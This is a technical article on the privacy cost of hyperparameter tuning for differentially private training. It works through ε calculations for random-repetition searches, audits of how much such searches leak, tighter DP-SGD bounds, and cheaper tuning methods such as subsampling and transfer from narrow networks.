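The condition is hard to meet at high orders. At λ = 11, ε̂ can't exceed about 0.095, and a DP-SGD run usually achieves such a small ε̂ only with a large δ̂, which the formula multiplies by μ. A Poisson draw can also be zero, with probability e^{−μ} (about 1 in 22,000 when μ = 10), and the algorithm then returns a fixed output that doesn't depend on the data.

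### A worked example

Suppose one training run is 0.1-zCDP. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (ρ-zCDP), which Bun and Steinke introduced, if it is (λ, ρλ)-RDP for every order λ > 1, so the RDP bound is proportional to the order. Gaussian noise gives a guarantee of exactly this form. DP-SGD with random batches does not quite fit this form, but Papernot and Steinke consider the approximation close enough for comparing searches.

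Let δ be one in a million, and convert from RDP with the standard rule, which comes from Mironov's *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017). For ρ-zCDP, the best order gives

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\log(1/\delta)} .$$

One run therefore has ε ≈ 2.45. Ten runs under composition are 1-zCDP, which gives ε ≈ 8.43.

If K follows the logarithmic distribution with mean 10, then γ ≈ 0.027 and the best orders are λ ≈ 13.7 and λ̂ ≈ 6.0. The published run contributes 1.37, the two selection terms 0.50 and 0.60, the average number of runs 0.18 and the conversion 1.09. The total is ε ≈ 3.74, less than half the ε that composition gives.

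The advantage of random search over composition grows with the number of runs. With a mean of 100 runs, the random search has ε ≈ 4.32, while composing 100 runs gives about 33.5. Papernot and Steinke describe the leakage from tuning in their abstract as "modest" under certain assumptions. That is fair compared with composition, but the ten-run search still raises ε by about half over a single run.

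### Which distribution to use

The logarithmic distribution has the smallest ε of the common choices partly because it often yields very few runs. The table compares four ways of choosing the number of runs, each averaging ten, with the same 0.1-zCDP base algorithm. The last column gives the published result's average percentile among the results a single run could produce. A single run would average the 50th percentile.

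| Number of runs | Total ε | Chance of at most one run | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, mean 10 | 3.74 | 27% | 75th |
| Geometric, mean 10 | 4.36 | 10% | 83rd |
| Poisson, mean 10 | 4.93 | 0.05% | 90th |
| Always 10 | 8.43 | 0% | 91st |

Drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution selects hyperparameters almost as well as fixing it at ten, at a much lower ε. That ε depends heavily on how precisely the analyst can calculate δ̂ for one run. *How to DP-fy ML* gives the example of a search that averages 100 runs, each a single pass over a million examples. The total ε was 2.42 with the logarithmic distribution and 2.76 with the geometric. With the Poisson, it was 4.18 using RDP alone, but 2.63 with a more exact accounting method for the single run.

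A low ε is of little use if the search never tries the best setting. With 100 settings and an average of 100 runs, the chance of missing the best one is about 69% if the number of runs follows the logarithmic distribution, 50% for the geometric and 37% for the Poisson. The formula above gives the logarithmic search about a 68% chance of making fewer than 50 runs, while the guide gives 60%.

More runs reduce the chance of missing the best setting, but they can require a lot of computation. To keep that chance below β with m settings, a geometric search needs an average of (m − 1)(1/β − 1) runs, which agrees with a requirement in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025). For 100 settings and β = 5%, that is 1,881 runs, while a Poisson search needs about 300.

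Papernot and Steinke reach similar conclusions from their own comparison, which also uses a 0.1-zCDP base algorithm. The Poisson distribution did very well at intermediate budgets. A truncated negative binomial with η = 0.5 did better when the goal was a very high percentile and the budget was at least ε = 4, while η = −0.5 did very poorly. They say the differences are fairly small, so the choice of distribution is unlikely to be critical.

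Papernot and Steinke then tested the distributions by tuning the learning rate of a convolutional network on MNIST, searching from 0.025 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. Every run used DP-SGD for 60 passes through the data, with batches of 256, a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.1. They repeated the experiment 500 times and averaged the best accuracy found at each total privacy budget. The Poisson distribution gave the best trade-off between accuracy and privacy. They describe the search as relatively simple. Because it tuned only one setting on an easy dataset, it is weak evidence about larger searches in which good combinations are rare.

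## What tuning costs in practice and how far the bound can be improved

Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that counting the hyperparameter search may double or even triple ε, which "could be prohibitive". Because ε is an exponent, doubling it squares the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of an outcome. That factor is about 20 at ε = 3, about 400 at ε = 6 and about 8,100 at ε = 9.

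As a compromise, they suggest reporting two guarantees, one for the base algorithm alone and one for the whole search. Ponomareva and colleagues give similar advice in *How to DP-fy ML*, and ask teams to state which uses of the private data each figure covers. Where possible, they prefer tuning on public data that resembles the private data. They also admit that the accounting is incomplete, because an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years may choose good starting values from experience, and nobody can calculate how much that choice reveals.

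Many researchers still report only the first number. Panda and colleagues, in the revised version of *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022), cite six papers as examples of researchers tuning heavily, often over hundreds of trials, and leaving the search out of the reported ε. One is the paper in which De and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 record. The ε reported for the tempered sigmoid results also excludes the search.

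The single-run figure is useful for comparing training algorithms, since it doesn't depend on how much tuning each team did. But it describes training once with settings fixed in advance, which is not what the team did. A patient whose record was in the data needs the second figure, which includes the tuning. To get a low second figure from random repetition, a team has to plan ahead, because the number of runs must be random and secret. A team that has already finished an ordinary grid search can only use composition.

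### Measuring what a search leaks

The proven bound is an upper limit, so the real leakage could be much lower. Zihang Xiang and colleagues investigated this in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, starting with an artificial base algorithm that has three possible results and depends only on whether the number of records is even or odd. The best result has a 10% chance when the number is even and 27% when it is odd, while the middle result has a 0.27% chance when it is even and 0.1% when it is odd. No probability changes by more than a factor of e, so one run is 1-DP.

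A search that makes 1,000 runs on average, with the number of runs drawn from a geometric distribution, publishes the middle result only if no run gives the best one. Publishing the middle result is about 19 times as likely with an even number of records as with an odd number. The privacy loss is therefore log 19.4, or 2.96, close to the theorem's upper limit of 3. No analysis that treats the base algorithm as a black box can reduce that limit much.

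Xiang and colleagues audited the more specific case of searches that use DP-SGD. In each trial they flipped a coin to decide whether to add a chosen record to the training data, then ran the whole search. An attacker who saw every noisy gradient of the winning run guessed whether the record had been added. The error rates over 2,000 trials give a lower bound on ε. For example, if an attacker wrongly reports the record in 10% of the trials without it and misses it in 60% of the trials with it, ε must be at least log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4, ignoring δ.

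The added record was artificial, with a gradient of length C along a single coordinate, which makes it easy to detect. In the most realistic audits, the other training data were ordinary images and the search selected a model by its loss on normal validation data. In the worst case, the added record was the only training example and the attacker also controlled how the search ranked the models. The table shows the results for a logarithmic search averaging about 21 runs and two proven upper bounds.

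| ε of one run | Audit with ordinary data | Worst-case audit | Bound specific to DP-SGD | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.88 | 1.17–1.19 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.99–1.41 | 2.09–2.36 | 2.92 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 1.91–2.13 | 4.28–4.68 | 5.70 | 6.80 |

The worst-case audits measured slightly more leakage than the guarantee for one run allows, so reporting ε = 1 for the whole tuning search is formally wrong.

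Xiang and colleagues read too much into the results with ordinary data when they take them as a sign that counting only one run may be safe in practice. The attackers in those tests didn't reach the ε of a single run, mostly because the gradients of the other training examples obscured the one they were looking for. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may know all the other records and can subtract their gradients.

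Even the worst-case audit may underestimate the leakage. When Xiang and colleagues changed the rule for ranking models in an idealised version of the attack, the measured leakage fell from 2.21 to 2.01 for a base ε of 2. Other rules might raise it, and the researchers do not know which rule would give the highest measurement. For a base ε of 1, the worst-case leakage of this search is between about 1.2 and 1.55.

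### A tighter bound for DP-SGD

The 1.55 comes from describing a single run in more detail. In the three-result example, the probabilities of the published result and the better result both change by the full factor of e. With Gaussian noise, only rare outputs change in probability that much and most change much less, a difference that a single pair (ε, δ) does not show.

Xiang and colleagues instead use a whole curve, r(a), which gives the lowest miss rate that any attack can achieve when its false-alarm rate is a. If f is the probability generating function of the number of runs K, the search has

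$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon+\max_{0\le a\le1}\log\frac{f'(1-a)}{f'(r(a))},$$

where ε is the guarantee of one run at a δ smaller by a factor of E[K]. The second term is the privacy loss from selection. The closer r(a) is to 1 − a, the harder it is for an attacker to learn anything from one run, and the smaller this term becomes. The formula works for any distribution of K, while Papernot and Steinke needed a separate calculation for each family.

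For a geometric search averaging 100 runs, with a base algorithm as private as one draw of Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the selection term is 3.3. If the analyst knows only that the base algorithm is (4.36, 10⁻⁵)-DP, the same formula gives about 7.6. Xiang and colleagues print 16.5 for the second case, but the term can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2, for this search. The improvement over Papernot and Steinke's RDP bound, which already uses more information than one (ε, δ) pair, is smaller. In the table, this improvement removes roughly a third to two-fifths of the extra ε that the general bound adds for tuning.

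When training uses random batches, the Gaussian curve that Xiang and colleagues use for DP-SGD is an approximation that becomes accurate only as the number of steps grows. A team that needs a strict guarantee would have to replace it in the formula with a proven lower bound on the true curve.

### When ordinary composition is better

Random repetition also restricts how a team can search for hyperparameters. Ponomareva and colleagues compare it with the alternatives, including the exponential mechanism, which selects a model at random but gives better models a higher probability.

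| Method | How privacy loss grows with the number of runs | Can later runs depend on earlier results? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on public data | No loss | Yes |
| Simple composition | In proportion | Yes |
| Advanced, Rényi or numerical composition | With the square root at best | Yes |
| Exponential mechanism | With the square root | No |
| Random number of runs | With the logarithm | No |

In small searches, fixed privacy overhead matters more than growth rates. Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, measured this overhead for Liu and Talwar's method. When δ is above zero, the method requires an extremely small δ for each run. Even a search that trains a single model needs a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for that run to finish with a total of 10⁻⁶. The smaller δ raises the run's ε, and the theorem's bound is three times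 that ε.

In their tests, this overhead multiplied ε by 4.8 for a dataset of 5,000 records and by 7.3 for 950,000, even with a single run. For the same ε, ordinary composition would allow 14 runs on 5,000 records or 175 runs on 100,000. Further runs add much less to ε. Going from one run to an average of 1,000 raised it from 0.49 to 0.69 on the largest dataset.

These figures don't apply to Papernot and Steinke's version, which was designed to work with RDP and avoids much of the overhead. With the 0.1-zCDP base algorithm from their comparison, a logarithmic search averaging ten runs has ε ≈ 3.74. Composition gives 3.52 for two runs and 4.37 for three, so it has the lower ε only if two runs are enough. Even with more runs, composition lets the team look at every model, publish several of them and use early results to decide what to try next.

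Mohapatra and colleagues also suggest making the search smaller. DP-SGD's best learning rate falls as the clipping norm rises, so they tuned the two together over a grid of 40 combinations. DPAdam, a private version of the Adam optimiser, adjusts its step sizes during training. With its learning rate left at the usual default, it needed only four candidates, one for each clipping norm.

The best accuracies were almost the same. For logistic regression on MNIST, the total ε was 1.14 with DPAdam and 3.01 with DP-SGD, and on a set of census records it was 1.91 and 5.01. Part of the difference comes from the accounting, because Mohapatra and colleagues used composition for DPAdam but Liu and Talwar's method for DP-SGD. They also checked the default settings on the same four datasets they used for the comparison. Panda and colleagues later tried a simplified variant of DPAdam from the same paper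 on ImageNet, where it reached 79% accuracy, against 87% for their own method. Default settings therefore can't always replace a search.

### Making each trial cheaper

Another approach is to tune on a small part of the data. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, put each record into a tuning set with probability 10% and run Papernot and Steinke's algorithm on that set alone. They then adjust the selected settings and train the final model on the remaining records or on the full dataset. Most records aren't used for tuning, which lowers its privacy loss for the same reason that random batches help DP-SGD.

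If tuning used batches of 128, training on the full dataset uses batches of about 1,280 and a learning rate ten times as high, which keeps the total noise in the model the same. This rule suits plain DP-SGD, but with DPAdam, Koskela and Kulkarni got better results by leaving the learning rate unchanged.

On three image datasets and a set of film reviews, their method gave better accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's for the same ε. It also needed about a sixth as many gradient calculations when the search averaged 15 runs, and about an eighth as many when the search averaged 45. For the image networks, they followed Papernot's earlier advice and replaced ReLU with tempered sigmoids.

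Panda and colleagues save privacy budget by giving each trial a small ε. They find good values for the product of the learning rate and the number of steps at two small budgets. They then draw a straight line through the two results, extend it to the larger budget set aside for the final run, and use the value it predicts. Composition accounts for the total privacy loss, so later runs can depend on the results of earlier ones.

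They compared the methods by training the last layer of a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10. Their method reached 70.5% accuracy, against 67% for Koskela and Kulkarni's and 66% for Papernot and Steinke's. When they trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, their method reached 62.6%. A single run with randomly chosen settings reached 44%, and a grid search whose privacy loss they did not count reached 68%. The difference between 62.6% and 68% is a rough estimate of how much counting the privacy loss from tuning still lowers accuracy on this task.

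Some of their advantage over the two earlier methods comes from tighter accounting and from good prior knowledge of where to search. They recommend fixed values for every other setting because these worked well in experiments, but the ε of a new search doesn't cover those experiments. The method also fails when the total privacy budget is very small and the task is hard, as on ImageNet, because the team learns nothing from trials with so little budget.

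Small models can also be used to tune large ones. In ordinary training, maximal update parametrisation scales each layer's learning rate with its width, so that the best rate for a narrow network also suits a wide one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show why this fails in private training. Clipping keeps the gradient signal at about the same strength whatever the width, but the strength of the noise grows with the square root of the width. If the whole update is held to a fixed size, a network four times as wide receives half as much signal.

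They solve this by adjusting the small network's noise and clipping until its noise-to-signal ratio matches the large network's in every layer. Learning rates transferred this way worked at least as well as separately tuned ones on several types of network, including a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2.

Wang and colleagues present this as a way to reduce computation, and trials on private data still use up privacy budget. But their formula implies that each trial on a narrow network uses less of that budget than a full-size trial, because a narrow network needs more noise to match the ratio. With the same batch size and clipping, a network one-sixteenth as wide needs four times the noise. Ignoring the effect of random batches, sixteen trials on it would have the same total RDP bound as one full-size run.

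Ghazi and colleagues let the final ε depend on which model is published. Their algorithm draws one secret random number k and skips each εᵢ-DP candidate with probability 1 − e^{−εᵢk}, so it skips the less private candidates more often. It then publishes the best of the models it trained. If the candidates have ε = 1, 2 and 4 and the algorithm publishes the one with ε = 1, the privacy loss is just over 2.

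This is useful for a hospital that needs a certain accuracy and wants the smallest ε that achieves it. The simplest approach is to keep doubling ε until the model is good enough, which can use four times the ideal budget. The drawback is that the hospital can't promise patients a privacy loss of about 2 in advance. Until it knows which candidate will be selected, it can only promise the figure for the least private one, just over 8. Ghazi and colleagues ran their experiments on linear regression, so the practical benefit for neural networks is still unclear.

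### Errors in the guarantee for one run

All these totals depend on the ε of a single run, and selection magnifies any error in it. If a run reported as 1-DP is actually 1.5-DP, the guaranteed ε for a logarithmic search under pure DP rises from 2 to 3.

Papernot and Thakurta warned against the common error of shuffling the data instead of sampling each batch at random. Papernot and Steinke's MNIST experiment shows how much this can matter. Each run makes 60 passes through the data with a noise multiplier of 1.1, which gives an ε of about 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the batches are random.

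Without the benefit of random sampling, one record can affect 60 noisy steps, one in each pass. The RDP bound is then 60λ/(2 × 1.1²), or about 24.8λ, which converts to ε ≈ 59. Shuffling may give better protection, but the standard proof doesn't show that it does. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that teams say whether they sampled at random and, if they didn't, also report the guarantee that doesn't rely on random sampling.

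Other mistakes are harder to notice. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each example using the average of its batch, lets one person's record influence the gradients of other examples, so clipping no longer limits that person's effect. Some optimisers save time by updating only the parameters with non-zero gradients, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds if they also leave out the noise on the rest.

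An audit can catch such errors by measuring a leak above the claimed ε, but it can also miss them. Using ordinary training data, Xiang and colleagues audited searches whose base runs had ε = 4 and measured a leak of at most 2.13. A team that wrongly claimed ε = 2.5 for one of those searches would have passed.
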